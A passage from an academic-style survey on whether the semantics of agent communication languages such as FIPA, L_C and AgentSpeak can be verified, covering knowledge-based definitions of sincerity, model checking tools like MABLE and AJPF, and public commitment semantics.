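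Verification works differently when a standard requires the sender not to know something, for example by forbidding it to ask questions it can already answer. To prove a violation, the checker has to find a setting of the agent's own variables in which it asks the question, and then show that all 256 hidden settings give the same answer, so a single combination is no longer enough. Computer scientists believe problems of this form are harder than those in co-NP. FIPA puts a condition of this kind on questions, although it uses belief instead of knowledge.

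These calculations also ignore the program's history. A bad combination of values does no harm if the program can never reach it, so a precise checker has to work out which combinations are reachable. This can take very long but is possible for programs with a fixed number of true-or-false variables, while for programs with unlimited memory it is impossible in general. Someone could write an agent that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and sends a false weather report if it finds one. A checker could not decide whether this agent conforms without settling Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can answer questions of this sort for all programs.

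### A hard logic and a missing link

The obstacles described so far concern how much work a checker has to do. They are easy to confuse with the lack of S, partly because FIPA's definitions have both problems.

A checker that had to reason in FIPA's full logic, SL, would sometimes never finish. Wooldridge pointed out that designers of agent communication languages typically use logics with several mental operators and with quantifiers such as "every" and "some", which can express statements like "every room on the third floor is free". Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can decide, for all formulas with quantifiers, whether one formula follows from others.

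One remedy is to remove the quantifiers from FIPA's logic of belief. For a single agent, the remaining logic is decidable, and determining whether one statement follows from others is again co-NP-complete. This is a large improvement, but it does not help with the ten-line Java program from FIPA's own list of acceptable agents.

At its extreme, the remedy would leave the semantic language with only two formulas, "Dov believes that it is raining" and "Dov does not believe that it is raining". Every question of logic in this language would be easy to decide. But Dov acts on its radar and reports its gauge, so whether it lied on the day of the sprinkler would still depend on which of the two variables S counts as the belief. Either choice satisfies the laws of FIPA's logic, because those laws relate an agent's beliefs to one another, for example by ruling out contradictory ones, but do not connect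 any belief to a variable.

The question about Dov has no definite answer until someone chooses S, so it would be misleading to call it undecidable. Every question in an undecidable problem has a definite answer, but no single procedure can answer them all correctly. Faster computers and better theorem provers make it easier to work in a hard logic, but they cannot provide a definition that is missing from the standard.

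A verification question can also be well defined but too hard to answer in general. Under Labrou and Finin's rule for KQML, an agent believes whatever it can prove. This rule links beliefs to programs once somebody has fixed what "prove" means. But if the agent's database contains formulas with quantifiers, it may be impossible to decide whether the agent can prove a given statement.

Nearly a decade after the first paper, Vieira, Moreira and two colleagues, including Wooldridge, still held in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (2007) that there is in general no way to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to programs. The words "in general" leave open that someone might do it for programs of a particular kind.

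### What a language designer can change

Wooldridge's 1998 paper also discusses the options open to designers of agent languages. These options correspond to the parts of the framework, because a designer who wants a checkable language has to change at least one of those parts.

The designer can choose a simpler semantic language. Reasoning then takes less computation, but the standard can no longer express some conditions, and Dov's case shows that simplifying the language achieves nothing on its own.

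A second possibility is to supply S by using only mental terms that are defined by program states. Wooldridge did this in 1999 with a small language in which an informing agent must know what it says. He calls such a semantics "grounded". However, the defined term may not match what people meant by the original one. If "belief" means only what the definition captures, a program may satisfy the standard and still deceive its customers in the ordinary sense.

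Alternatively, the designer can allow only agent programs that store their beliefs as an explicit list. This makes S much easier to write down, but it excludes FIPA's small Java agents. FIPA's members had a commercial reason to resist such a restriction, since a standard that prescribes an agent's internal design rules out existing products.

The designer can also still allow any kind of program but change the conditions so that they concern public events instead of mental states. A language defined by protocols, for instance, might allow only an inform or a refusal to follow a question. S then needs only the record of messages. Agerri objected that when a standard fixes only the order of messages, communication becomes an exchange of meaningless tokens. This is too strong as a description of every protocol, but a rule about order does not limit what an agent asserts. A hotel's agent could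 reply "yes, a room is free" to every question without breaking the rule, even when the hotel is full.

Finally, the designer can leave the definitions as they are and give up on verification. Wooldridge wrote that software engineers were unlikely to accept the language without a practical method to verify conformance.

### The verifier gets the program

Wooldridge refers to an independent observer in his informal definition, but he begins the formal statement of the problem by giving the verifier the agent's program. Every complexity result above depends on the same assumption. The formulas G and F are available only to someone who can read the code or who trusts a description of it.

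Some independent observers have the code, such as a testing laboratory that certifies a vendor's agent under a promise of secrecy, but the traveller who was promised a hotel room does not. The hotel's agent sends messages from the hotel's own computer, and even with a proof that some version of the program conforms, the traveller would not know which version was running on the day of the booking.

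A grounded semantics therefore solves the problem of attribution but not the problem of access. Agerri lists two separate requirements for an agent language. It should be grounded, so that statements about agents correspond to properties of programs, and public, so that people can monitor whether agents follow it.

### Code, conduct and published rules

In *Verification and Compliance Testing*, Frank Guerin and Jeremy Pitt (2003) consider agents that enter legally binding contracts for their owners, for example in electronic markets. Their framework allows several notions of verification, depending on whether the checker has access to the agent's internals, a record of its behaviour, or only the published specification of the language. What the checker can establish in each case depends on how the language defines its messages.

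| How the language defines messages | Checker has the agent's program | Checker has a record of public behaviour | Checker has only the published specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| By beliefs, with no rule for finding them in a program (FIPA) | No verdict, because nothing identifies the belief | No verdict, though contradictions may arouse suspicion | What would be true if every agent complied |
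| By beliefs or knowledge that program states define | Whether the agent will always comply, unless the problem is too hard | In general no verdict, because different programs can send the same messages | What would be true if every agent complied |
| By public rules or commitments | Whether the agent will always comply, unless the problem is too hard | Whether the agent has broken a rule so far | What would be true if every agent complied |

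Only the specification is available to everyone. Before joining an auction, a trader can use the rules alone to prove that the auction always ends, or that two agents that obey the rules can never get stuck waiting for each other. Such a proof does not show whether a given participant obeys the rules.

A checker who has the agent's program can try to prove that the agent will comply even in situations that have never arisen. An owner would like to know this before letting the agent sign contracts. A record of the agent's past behaviour can't prove it, because a hotel's agent that has honoured a hundred bookings may still break the next one.

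The record also has to contain the relevant events. An observer who sees the booking but not the traveller's arrival cannot tell whether the hotel honoured the booking. If an agent undertakes to deliver a box by Friday, an observer can tell on Saturday whether it did. Without a deadline, no finite record can show a breach, because the delivery may still come. A designer who wants observers to detect violations must therefore write rules that an agent can break at a definite moment.

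Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, described open systems, such as electronic markets, as ones whose members come from different developers and have conflicting goals, so that they may choose not to conform or may fail to. Competitors in a market seldom show one another their code, so most participants cannot carry out the checks that need the program. Of the remaining checks, only comparing a record of behaviour with public rules allows an outsider to judge a particular agent. That may be enough for a legal dispute, since a court hearing a claim for breach of contract mostly needs to know what each party undertook and what it then did.

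A language built on public commitments can still include conditions that fall outside the bottom row of the table. Singh's social semantics, for example, defines each message partly by the commitments it creates and partly by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Agerri observed that only the commitments are public. The beliefs and intentions are private mental states, and Singh does not show how to ground them in a computational model. We should therefore apply the table to each condition on a message separately. When a hotel's agent reports that a room is free, the traveller may be able to check whether the hotel has honoured the resulting commitment but have no way to check whether the agent believed the report.

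## Can what an agent knows be defined by the states of its program?

FIPA's standard has no rule that links beliefs to programs. In 1999 Wooldridge borrowed such a rule from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and cooperate by exchanging messages. Engineers in that field were used to explaining their designs in mental terms. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives the typical remark that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it "knows" that its packet has arrived and can safely discard it. Engineers can say this of a sender that keeps no list of beliefs. Halpern, Moses and several colleagues worked out what the remark means and arrived at a definition of knowledge that applies to any program.

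### What a state rules out

A global state combines the local states of all the agents (their variables and positions in the code) with the state of the world around them. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, put the definition in one sentence: an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every global state of the system where the agent has the same local state as it has now. In symbols, with s_i for agent i's part of the global state s:

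```
K_i φ holds in s   if and only if   φ holds in every possible s' with s'_i = s_i
```

Logics of knowledge and belief usually start from a given set of situations that an agent regards as possible. In *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, Sergot (2008) repeats to his students the common criticism that such models have no clear connection with the states of a real computer. The approach described here uses the program's own states to make that connection.

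The four-line program reads a rain gauge and reports rain when the gauge is wet. If only rain can wet the gauge, and the weather does not change between reading and reporting, then it is raining in every possible global state where the program is at its reporting line, so the program knows that it is raining. If a garden sprinkler can also wet the gauge, it is not raining in some of the possible global states where the program is at that line, so the program does not know that it is raining, even though its code is the same.

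The program needs no belief store to know that it is raining. It would know this even if its programmer made it erase the gauge reading just before the report, because it can reach the line that makes the report only after a wet reading. Someone who has the code and a description of the surroundings can therefore work out what even one of FIPA's small Java agents knows.

In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) show that very simple programs can even have knowledge about one another. In their example, a sender must get a bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose any message. The sender transmits the bit in every round until it gets an acknowledgement. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends acknowledgements forever. The sender's local state consists of the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver's local state is "nothing yet", 0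 or 1.

The sender's bit is 1 in every possible global state where the receiver is in state 1, so a receiver in that state knows the bit. The receiver has the bit in every possible global state where the sender has an acknowledgement, so a sender with an acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the bit. But the receiver never knows that an acknowledgement has arrived, because its state is the same whether or not one has. The sender stops transmitting exactly when it knows that the receiver knows the bit. It therefore meets both the sincerity and relevance parts of FIPA's condition on inform, if we replace "believe" with "know" in that condition.

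Fagin and colleagues apply the definition even to wires, and admit that this may seem strange. They describe knowledge in this sense as external, meaning that a designer ascribes it to an agent when reasoning about the system. The agent need not compute what it knows or be able to answer questions about it.

### Four kinds of message

Wooldridge used this definition to give meanings to a small communication language, L_C, which he offered as a proof of concept. The content of its messages is written in a logic with quantifiers, a knowledge operator K_i, and operators for time such as "at the next moment" and "until". The language has four performatives.

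| Message from i to j | Informal meaning | Condition on i when it sends the message |
|---|---|---|
| inform (φ) | φ is true | i knows φ |
| ask-whether (φ) | is φ true? | i knows neither φ nor not-φ |
| commit (α, φ) | i will do α before φ becomes true | i knows that it will |
| refrain (α, φ) | i will not do α until φ becomes true | i knows that it will not |

Like FIPA, Wooldridge gives each message a rational effect that the receiver has no duty to bring about. The rational effect of inform is that the receiver eventually knows φ. He drops FIPA's relevance condition, so an agent may state a price that the other side has already accepted, as Singh's haggling agents needed to do.

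An L_C agent that commits to delivering a box must know that it will do so, whereas a FIPA agent that agrees to deliver one need only intend to. Since nobody can know a falsehood, the delivery has to follow. If the box might get lost in some possible run of the system, the L_C agent cannot commit. Wooldridge's formula for commit requires the agent to act eventually, because it negates the formula for refrain, and an agent that never acts has refrained. This contradicts his comment that an agent may commit and never act if φ never comes true.

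### From a program to a formula

To check a program, Wooldridge translates the whole system of agents into one long formula, which he calls its theory. A run is an infinite sequence of global states, one for each moment, and the theory is true of exactly those runs that the system can produce. He only sketches the translation, which follows a standard method for programs that run side by side. For a program that first sets x to 5 and then jumps to line 3 if x is 5, the theory would contain formulas like these:

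```
start                     ⇒  at(0)
at(0) ∧ acts              ⇒  ○( at(1) ∧ x = 5 )
at(1) ∧ x = 5 ∧ acts      ⇒  ○ at(3)
```

Here at(0) means that the agent is at line 0, "acts" means that this agent takes the next step, and ○ means "at the next moment". To these Wooldridge adds simple rules about knowledge, such as that an agent knows the values of its own variables:

```
x = n  ⇒  K_i (x = n)
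```

The program conforms if the conditions in the table follow from the theory by logic alone. For inform, this means proving that whenever the agent sends the message, it knows the content:

```
do_i (inform_i,j (φ))  ⇒  K_i φ
```

### An agent that counts to seven

Wooldridge's example is a program of eight lines with one variable:

```
0  x := 5
1  if x = 5 then go to 3
2  inform j that x ≠ 5
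3  refrain from informing j that x > 6, until x = 7
4  if x > 6 then go to 7
5  x := x + 1
6  go to 4
7  inform j that x > 6
```

The agent sets x to 5, jumps to line 3 and commits not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x is 7. It then runs the loop in lines 4 to 6 twice, which raises x to 6 and then to 7. The test in line 4 now succeeds, so the agent jumps to line 7 and makes its announcement.

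The message in line 7 conforms because the agent can reach that line only by the jump in line 4, which requires x to be greater than 6. The agent knows the value of x, so it also knows that x is greater than 6. The undertaking in line 3 is about the future. From line 3 with x at 5, the agent can only count upwards, and it cannot reach line 7 before x is 7. The agent will fulfil the undertaking in every global state with that local state, so it knows that it will.

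That leaves line 2, where the agent would say that x is not 5. The agent could get there only by failing the test in line 1, but x has just become 5, and no later line jumps back that far. Line 2 therefore never runs and cannot violate the semantics. If the programmer deletes the jump in line 1, the agent goes straight from line 0 to line 2 and informs j that x is not 5 while x is 5. An agent cannot know something false, so the program now violates the semantics.

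Other changes have less obvious results. Suppose line 0 sets x to 9 and the jump is restored. The agent fails the test in line 1 and sends a true message in line 2. It gives its undertaking in line 3, then jumps from line 4 to line 7 and correctly announces that x is greater than 6. The program still violates the semantics, because x was never 7 and the agent broke its undertaking. The fault is in line 3, where the agent promised something it was not going to do.

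All the messages in the example are about the agent's own variable or its own future messages. A statement about the agent's own variables is true exactly when the agent knows it, so the example does not show how the rule works when an agent reports on the outside world.

### An honest mistake breaks the rule

Under this definition, an agent knows φ if φ is true in every global state where the agent has the same local state as it does now. The actual global state is one of these, so φ must be true there, and the definition does not allow false beliefs. The corresponding rule in FIPA's logic of belief requires only that an agent's beliefs not contradict one another.

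This difference reverses some of the verdicts on the two weather agents if rain always wets the gauges and the radar never errs. Avi has only a rain gauge, while Dov reports its gauge's reading but trusts its radar.

| | Avi, if the rule requires belief | Dov, if the rule requires belief | Avi, if the rule requires knowledge | Dov, if the rule requires knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: rain | complies | complies | violates | complies |
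| Tuesday: sprinkler | complies | violates | violates | violates |
| Wednesday: dry | complies | complies | complies | complies |

Avi violates the knowledge rule even on Monday, when its report is true, because its local state would have been the same if a sprinkler had wet the gauge. Dov's radar rules out the sprinkler. Dov therefore has a better record of following the rule than Avi, even though Avi is honest and Dov's owner set it up to mislead customers.

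The definition settles the dispute over which of Dov's two variables counts. Knowledge depends on the whole local state, so the owner cannot leave the radar out. Under this definition, Dov knows on Tuesday it is not raining.

### Agents that know every theorem

An agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. It also knows whatever is true in all possible global states. Halpern and Moses point out that this holds even for a processor that is always in the same state and so cannot distinguish one situation from another.

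Mathematical facts show how far this definition is from the ordinary meaning of "know". Suppose an agent has a 300-digit number in its memory, guesses by coin toss that the number is prime, and informs another agent that it is. If the number is prime, it is prime in every global state where the agent has that number in memory. By the definition, the agent therefore knew it was prime, and its lucky guess conforms to L_C. The agent may never ask a faster computer whether the number is prime, useful as the answer would be, because L_C forbids questions to which the asker knows the answer.

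Halpern and Moses accepted that their definition of knowledge ignores computing power, and thought a different one was often necessary where knowledge has to match what a processor can do. FIPA's logic idealises belief in a similar way, but this has less effect because nobody could apply the logic to a particular program.

### A verdict on the whole system

Whether an agent knows something depends on which global states are possible, and the agent's own code does not determine that. Suppose a hotel's agent marks a room as free in its database and is the only program that can sell the room. The agent then knows the room is free. If the hotel also lets its front desk sell rooms without updating the database at once, the agent no longer knows this, and its messages break the rule even though its code has not changed. In an open market, where new agents join all the time, each arrival could invalidate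 a certificate of conformance.

Fagin and colleagues also leave it to the person who designs or analyses the system to decide what is possible. Avi's vendor would like to write that only rain can wet the gauge, which would make Avi conform, much as Singh's designer made a program comply by editing its manual. But the vendor's statement is a claim about the world, and someone could refute it by showing that a neighbour's sprinkler also wets the gauge, whereas nobody could refute a vendor's declaration that a certain variable represented a belief.

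Wooldridge's formal definition has a narrower flaw. It compares the agent's present state only with other moments in the same run, whereas Fagin and colleagues compare it with moments in every possible run. Suppose a traveller's agent asks whether a hotel has a lift, and the hotel has one throughout the run. Then the hotel has a lift at every moment when the agent is in its present state, so by this definition the agent already knows the answer, and its question breaks the rule. Including runs in which the hotel has no lift would repair the definition.

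This makes the problem of access worse, because a verifier needs both the code of the agent under test and a reliable model of anything else that could make its messages false. Even the eight-line example is incomplete. A sender in L_C must wait until the other agent has executed a "receive" instruction, and Wooldridge does not give the other agent's program. By contrast, *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999) concludes that a test of compliance in an open system can use only the agents' behaviour, because the agents are autonomous and differ in design.

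### Truth in place of sincerity

For many programs, the sincerity condition that a sender must know what it says is equivalent to a rule that it must never say anything false. Suppose an agent's local state determines which message it sends, and the message is about the present. If the agent always knows what it says, its messages are always true. Conversely, suppose its messages are true in every possible run. Then in any global state where the agent has the same local state as it does now, it could send the same message, and the message would be true there. The agent therefore knows that the message is true.

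One can reply that software agents need nothing more. Wooldridge stressed that he was concerned only with software, not with human speech. A traveller who wants a room gains little from learning that the hotel's agent was sincere but wrong. When a message is about prices, account balances or other facts that the sender's own records determine, the receiver wants accuracy, and a vendor can reasonably promise it.

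The reply is weaker for agents that observe the outside world, since nearly every sensor can fail. If the model of the system includes those failures, an agent with a thermometer is never allowed to report the temperature. It can still conform by claiming less, for example "my gauge is wet" instead of "it is raining". But Dov could also mislead its customers this way on Tuesday, by truthfully reporting a wet gauge without mentioning the radar. FIPA's sincerity condition would not catch this either, because Dov believes that its gauge is wet.

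A weaker rule, that an agent must not inform another of something it knows to be false, would recover some of the difference between a lie and a mistake. Avi complies with this rule on all three days and Dov violates it only on Tuesday, exactly as under a rule about belief. But this works only if the radar is infallible. If the radar might have missed a shower, Dov does not strictly know on Tuesday that it is dry, so the rule permits Dov to report rain.

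When evidence is fallible, we need a notion of belief that allows for error. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern add a measure of how plausible each agent finds the possible states. Roughly, an agent believes φ if it knows that it finds φ more plausible than not-φ. If Dov finds a sprinkler more plausible than a faulty radar, it believes on Tuesday that the weather is dry, and lies when it reports rain. But Dov's code need not contain such a measure, so someone has to supply it. Dov's owner could insist that Dov considers radar faults very common and therefore did not lie.

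Other logicians start from beliefs that an agent stores explicitly. In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018), each agent has a set of formulas that determines which situations it regards as possible. *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) extends the approach to beliefs that matter to the agent to different degrees. Such an agent can be sincere even when it is wrong about the world, and an inspector knows where to look for its beliefs. However, the definition no longer covers every program, only those that store beliefs explicitly.

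## Can agents that store their beliefs explicitly be checked?

Some programming languages make every agent keep a list of its beliefs, so an inspector knows where to look for them. Programmers call these BDI languages, after the beliefs, desires and intentions that an agent's program contains as data. Anand Rao introduced one of the most influential, AgentSpeak, in 1996.

An AgentSpeak programmer writes a belief base, which is a list of simple statements such as "raining", and a library of plans. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a series of steps. A weather agent might have these three plans:

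```
+gauge(wet)   : true     <-  +raining.
+gauge(dry)   : true     <-  -raining.
+customer(C)  : raining  <-  ?address(C,A); .send(A, tell, raining).
```

When the agent perceives a wet gauge, the first plan adds "raining" to its beliefs, and when the gauge turns dry, the second plan removes it. When a new customer signs up while the agent believes it is raining, the third plan has the agent look up the customer's address and send a report there. A plan the agent has begun to carry out is one of its intentions.

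An AgentSpeak agent believes a statement exactly when an entry in its belief base matches it. This notion of belief is much weaker than FIPA's, but it lets anyone who can read the belief base see immediately what the agent believes. The entries cannot contain "not" or "if", so the agent draws no conclusions from them and can never hold both a statement and its negation. It may still store both "open(door)" and "closed(door)".

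### What a message does to its receiver

Vieira and colleagues defined exactly how an AgentSpeak agent processes a message. In their example, a robot called r1 watches a burning building from a helicopter and sees the fire spreading south. It tells r2, the commander on the ground, and the following happens:

1. The network moves the message from r1's outbox to r2's inbox.
2. At the start of a reasoning cycle, r2 picks a message from its inbox, using priorities that its programmer has set.
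3. r2 runs a test, also supplied by its programmer, of whether to accept this kind of message from this sender. If the test fails, r2 discards the message.
4. If the test succeeds, r2 adds "spreading(south)[r1]" to its belief base. The name in brackets records the source.
5. The new belief is an event, so it can trigger a plan. Here r2 orders the nearest firefighting robot to the south side.

Beliefs from the agent's own sensors have the mark "percept" instead, and those the agent adds itself have the mark "self". A plan can require particular sources, for example two named witnesses before the agent acts on an accusation of cheating. If r1 later withdraws its report, r2 deletes r1's mark, and deletes the belief too if it has no other source.

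The mark shows who sent a statement, but not whether the sender believed it. Vieira and colleagues call it "an indication only, unless agent veracity is guaranteed". The mark also does not show where the sender got the information. If a third robot asks r2 whether the fire is spreading south, r2 answers yes because of r1's report, and the third robot records r2 as the source.

The marks also leave some doubt about what r2 believes. By the matching rule, r2 believes that the fire is spreading south as soon as it stores r1's report. But when Vieira and colleagues describe how two agents come to share a belief, they read such an entry as r2's belief that r1 believes the statement. On that reading, r2 believes the statement itself only if it also has an entry marked "self". A standard would have to choose between these readings, because an agent that passes on hearsay is sincere only under the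 matching rule.

### Sending without a check

AgentSpeak ties an agent's messages to its beliefs only when the agent answers a question. If the agent accepts the question "is it raining?", the interpreter searches the belief base and composes the reply from what it finds, so the agent can ignore the question but cannot give an answer that contradicts its belief base.

When a plan contains an instruction to send a message, the interpreter puts the message in the outbox. The rule for sending has no condition on the sender's beliefs, so an agent with an empty belief base can announce that it is raining.

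Even an honest programmer can write an agent that breaks FIPA's sincerity condition. An AgentSpeak agent carries out one step of one plan per cycle and may switch plans between cycles. Suppose a customer signs up while the weather agent believes that it is raining. The agent starts its third plan, which is to look up the customer's address and then tell the customer that it is raining. After the lookup, the gauge turns dry, and the agent switches to its second plan and deletes the belief "raining". When it returns to the third plan, it tells the customer that it is raining, which it no longer believes.

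Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak, lets programmers mark a plan as atomic, so that once the agent starts the plan, it finishes it before turning to any other. The programmer also has to repeat the test for "raining" inside the atomic plan, just before the agent sends the message. Otherwise the agent might pick the third plan while "raining" is still in the belief base, but carry out a pending deletion before starting the plan. Faults like this depend on timing, so ordinary testing can easily miss them.

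### Searching every state

Model checking can find such faults automatically. A model checker starts from a program's initial state and follows every step the program could take next, including every possible choice and every order in which plans or agents could take turns. It records the states it has visited to avoid exploring them twice. If it finds a run that violates the required property, it prints that run as a counterexample. If it has explored every reachable state without finding one, the property holds in every possible run. The search is certain to end only if the number of states is finite.

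Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, applied this technique to FIPA's problem. They created MABLE, a programming language that resembles C but gives each agent a store of beliefs, desires and intentions. Developers define the performatives themselves, in a file separate from the agents' programs. One possible entry for inform is:

```
i:inform(j, phi)
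(believe i phi)
(believe j (intend i (believe j phi)))
```

The second line is a precondition, so an agent that reaches an instruction to inform waits until it believes the content. If it never does, it waits forever. The third line gives the effect on the receiver, which comes to believe that the sender intends it to believe the content. If a developer replaces the second line with "1", which stands for "true", the agent sends its message at once, whatever it believes. Developers can therefore try different standards on the same agents without rewriting the agents.

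The published example has two agents. The first begins with the beliefs that a is 10, b is 2 and c is 5, picks one of them at random and informs the second agent of it. Wooldridge and colleagues then stated the sincerity condition for one of these messages as a claim to check:

```
[] ( (happens agent1 send(inform agent2 of (a == 10));)
     -> (believe agent1 (a == 10)) );
```

The brackets at the start mean "always", and "happens" means that the instruction is the next one the agent will execute. So the claim is that whenever agent 1 is about to inform agent 2 that a is 10, agent 1 believes it. MABLE translates the program and the claim into the input language of SPIN, an existing model checker, and SPIN found the claim valid. Wooldridge and colleagues then deleted the line that gave agent 1 this belief and set the precondition to 1. The claim failed, because agent 1 could send the message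 without believing it.

This is the sincerity part of FIPA's precondition, tested at the moment of sending, as FIPA requires. The example is small enough that a person can see both results by reading the code. Checking a larger program of about 250 lines, in which a manager offers a task to two bidders, took about six minutes for each of two properties on a 500 MHz PC.

### One checker for several languages

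MABLE can check only programs written in MABLE. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presented tools for BDI languages in general. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a set of Java components for building interpreters for such languages. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends an existing model checker for Java programs so that users can state properties about beliefs, goals, intentions and actions.

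In AJPF, an agent believes a statement if the belief test of its programming language succeeds for that statement. The tools can therefore check a system whose agents use different languages, and Dennis and colleagues did this with three languages. But "believes" may mean something slightly different for each agent.

Small systems have few states. With three agents bidding for one task, AJPF needed 152 states to check that a given agent eventually believes the goal achieved. A more demanding example has two robots that collect and burn rubbish on a grid of 25 squares. The property is that the first robot at some point intends to continue checking the grid and believes that it is doing so. Earlier work had already checked this property with tools built specifically for AgentSpeak, which allows a comparison:

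| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated for Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| AgentSpeak on Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AIL and AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF visited far fewer states than Spin but took about 1.4 seconds per state, compared with a fifth of a millisecond for Spin. For each step an agent takes, AJPF has to work through many low-level instructions of the underlying Java interpreter. Dennis and colleagues found that the number of states grew exponentially as they added agents, and their task-allocation tests stopped at six agents.

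None of the properties they report results for is a sincerity condition. A user could try to write one, such as "whenever the agent's action is to report rain, it believes that it is raining". But AJPF treats an action as the agent's current action until some agent takes another action that changes the environment. If sending a message counts as such an action, an honest agent that reports rain and then sees the sky clear would violate the formula, even though it believed the report when it sent it. MABLE's "happens" avoids this problem because it refers to the state just before the agent sends the message.

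### A check before each message

France Télécom, where Sadek had developed the logic behind FIPA's definitions, instead extended JADE, a Java platform for building agents. JADE itself did not use the formal meaning of FIPA messages. Pautret (2006), in *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, explains how the extension makes agents process messages according to that meaning.

Before an agent sends any of FIPA's four primitive messages, the add-on looks up the message's feasibility precondition and checks whether it holds in the agent's belief base. If not, the add-on does not send the message and records a failure. Unlike a model checker, the add-on cannot show in advance that an agent will never attempt an insincere message, but it does not have to search through possible states.

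The add-on treats incoming messages differently. When an agent receives an inform message saying that the temperature is 10, the add-on derives from FIPA's definition that the sender believes this, intends the receiver to believe it, and now thinks the receiver does believe it. Whether the receiver adopts the belief depends on a rule written by its programmer. In Pautret's demonstration, a temperature sensor rejects everything other agents tell it about the temperature.

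But even this sceptical sensor records that the sender believes what it said. This implements FIPA's property 5, and the receiver's software cannot test whether it holds. The sender might be an ordinary JADE program that never checks its messages against any beliefs. The add-on therefore enforces sincerity only on the agents that use it and assumes that all other senders are sincere.

The add-on also goes beyond FIPA on the sending side. After an agent sends an inform, it records that the receiver believes the content. If the receiver is the sceptical sensor, this belief is false, and FIPA's relevance condition would stop the sender from informing the sensor again.

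### The same beliefs and different conduct

Singh had objected that two agents may hold identical lists of beliefs and use them differently. Vieira and colleagues answered that within a BDI language their approach has none of the drawbacks he pointed out. We can test this with Dov, the agent that rolls in its awning according to its radar but gives customers the reading of its rain gauge. In AgentSpeak, its owner might write:

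```
+gauge(wet)   : true  <-  +raining; .send(customer, tell, raining).
+radar(rain)  : true  <-  roll_in(awning).
```

When a sprinkler wets the gauge under a clear sky, Dov adds "raining" to its beliefs, tells the customer that it is raining and leaves the awning out. A model checker would confirm that Dov has "raining" in its belief base whenever it sends the report. Dov is therefore sincere by AgentSpeak's definition, but the entry serves only to make it count as sincere. Another agent could have exactly the same entries but roll in its awning because of "raining".

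This resembles Singh's example of the programmer who makes a program comply by adding a comment. Here the owner has to add an instruction that actually changes the agent's state, but this takes no more effort. Vieira and colleagues are right that everyone who applies their definition will reach the same verdict on Dov. They also acknowledge that an agent's behaviour depends on its plans as well as its beliefs. Singh's objection remains as a doubt about whether such an entry deserves to be called a belief.

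In the JADE add-on, the list of stored facts may not even determine how an agent answers questions. Suppose two agents store the fact that the temperature is 10, and someone asks each whether it is above 15. An agent whose programmer has supplied a rule relating the two statements answers no. An agent without the rule cannot answer, because its software treats "temperature" and "temperature_gt" as unrelated words. Programmers write these rules, which Pautret calls filters, in Java, and the add-on applies them before it searches the stored facts. The agent queries the same belief base when it checks a message before sending it, so a programmer could write a filter that reports "raining" as believed whenever the agent is about to say it.

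An inspector who has the code can check the agent's plans as well as its stored beliefs, because both are explicit. In Dov's program, only the plan that sends the report uses "raining". The inspector could also use a model checker to test whether Dov always rolls in the awning after coming to believe that it is raining, and Dov would fail. But somebody has to decide that an agent that believes it is raining ought to roll in its awning, and this depends on what the agent wants, as it did with the umbrella. The inspector can read the agent's goals in the code, while an outsider has to guess them.

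A determined owner could evade such a check by using one word for rain in the agent's messages and another in its plans. To prevent this, a standard would have to fix the vocabulary as well as the meaning of "believe", and someone would have to check that the program uses no other word to mean "raining".

### Where these checks work

All the model-checking results above require the program of every agent in the system and a model of the system's environment. MABLE programs cannot take outside input during a check, so the developer must write an extra agent to act as the environment. With AJPF, the user writes the environment in Java. If the model leaves out the sprinkler, the checker will not explore runs in which a sprinkler wets the gauge.

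The checked program may also differ from the one that customers deal with. Dennis and colleagues did not prove that their interpreters follow the languages' official definitions. Wooldridge and colleagues suggested automatically translating verified MABLE programs into Java for JADE, and wrote that one could then "plausibly (if not entirely accurately)" claim that the result respects FIPA's semantics.

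These conditions are easiest to meet when one group writes all the agents. In 2006 a team of five AgentSpeak agents, four gold miners and a leader, won an agent programming contest. Its developers had all the code and no reason to make the agents deceive one another, so a sincerity check on such a team would mainly find bugs. In an open market, a hotel would have to show its agent's program to a verifier that the travellers trust.

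The hotel would also have to use a language that the verifier accepts, giving up the freedom of internal design that FIPA allowed. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their semantics applies, strictly speaking, only to AgentSpeak agents, and suggest translating messages to and from agents in other languages. A hotel could instead keep its old booking program and put a small AgentSpeak agent in front of it to handle messages. The verifier could then prove that this agent never reports a free room unless "free(room)" is in its belief base, but the old program would still control when that belief is added.

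## Do public commitments remove the need to check beliefs?

Singh proposed to base the meaning of messages on public commitments. When one agent informs another of something, it takes on an obligation to that agent, which both can point to later. The obligation holds whatever happens inside the sender's program. For example, if a hotel's agent reports a free room and a traveller arrives to find it taken, the traveller may not care what the agent believed, but the agent must still answer for its report.

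If an inform is defined as the creation of a commitment, the standard also covers liars. A liar then performs an inform and takes on the same commitment as an honest sender, whereas under FIPA's definition a liar performs no inform at all.

### Three commitments in one message

Singh started from an idea of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that a speaker implicitly makes three claims with every statement: that it is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in making it. A listener can challenge any of them. Singh turned each claim into a commitment. When agent x informs agent y that p, x takes on all three:

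```
objective:    C(x, y, p)
subjective:   C(x, y, xBp)
practical:    C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇝ p)
```

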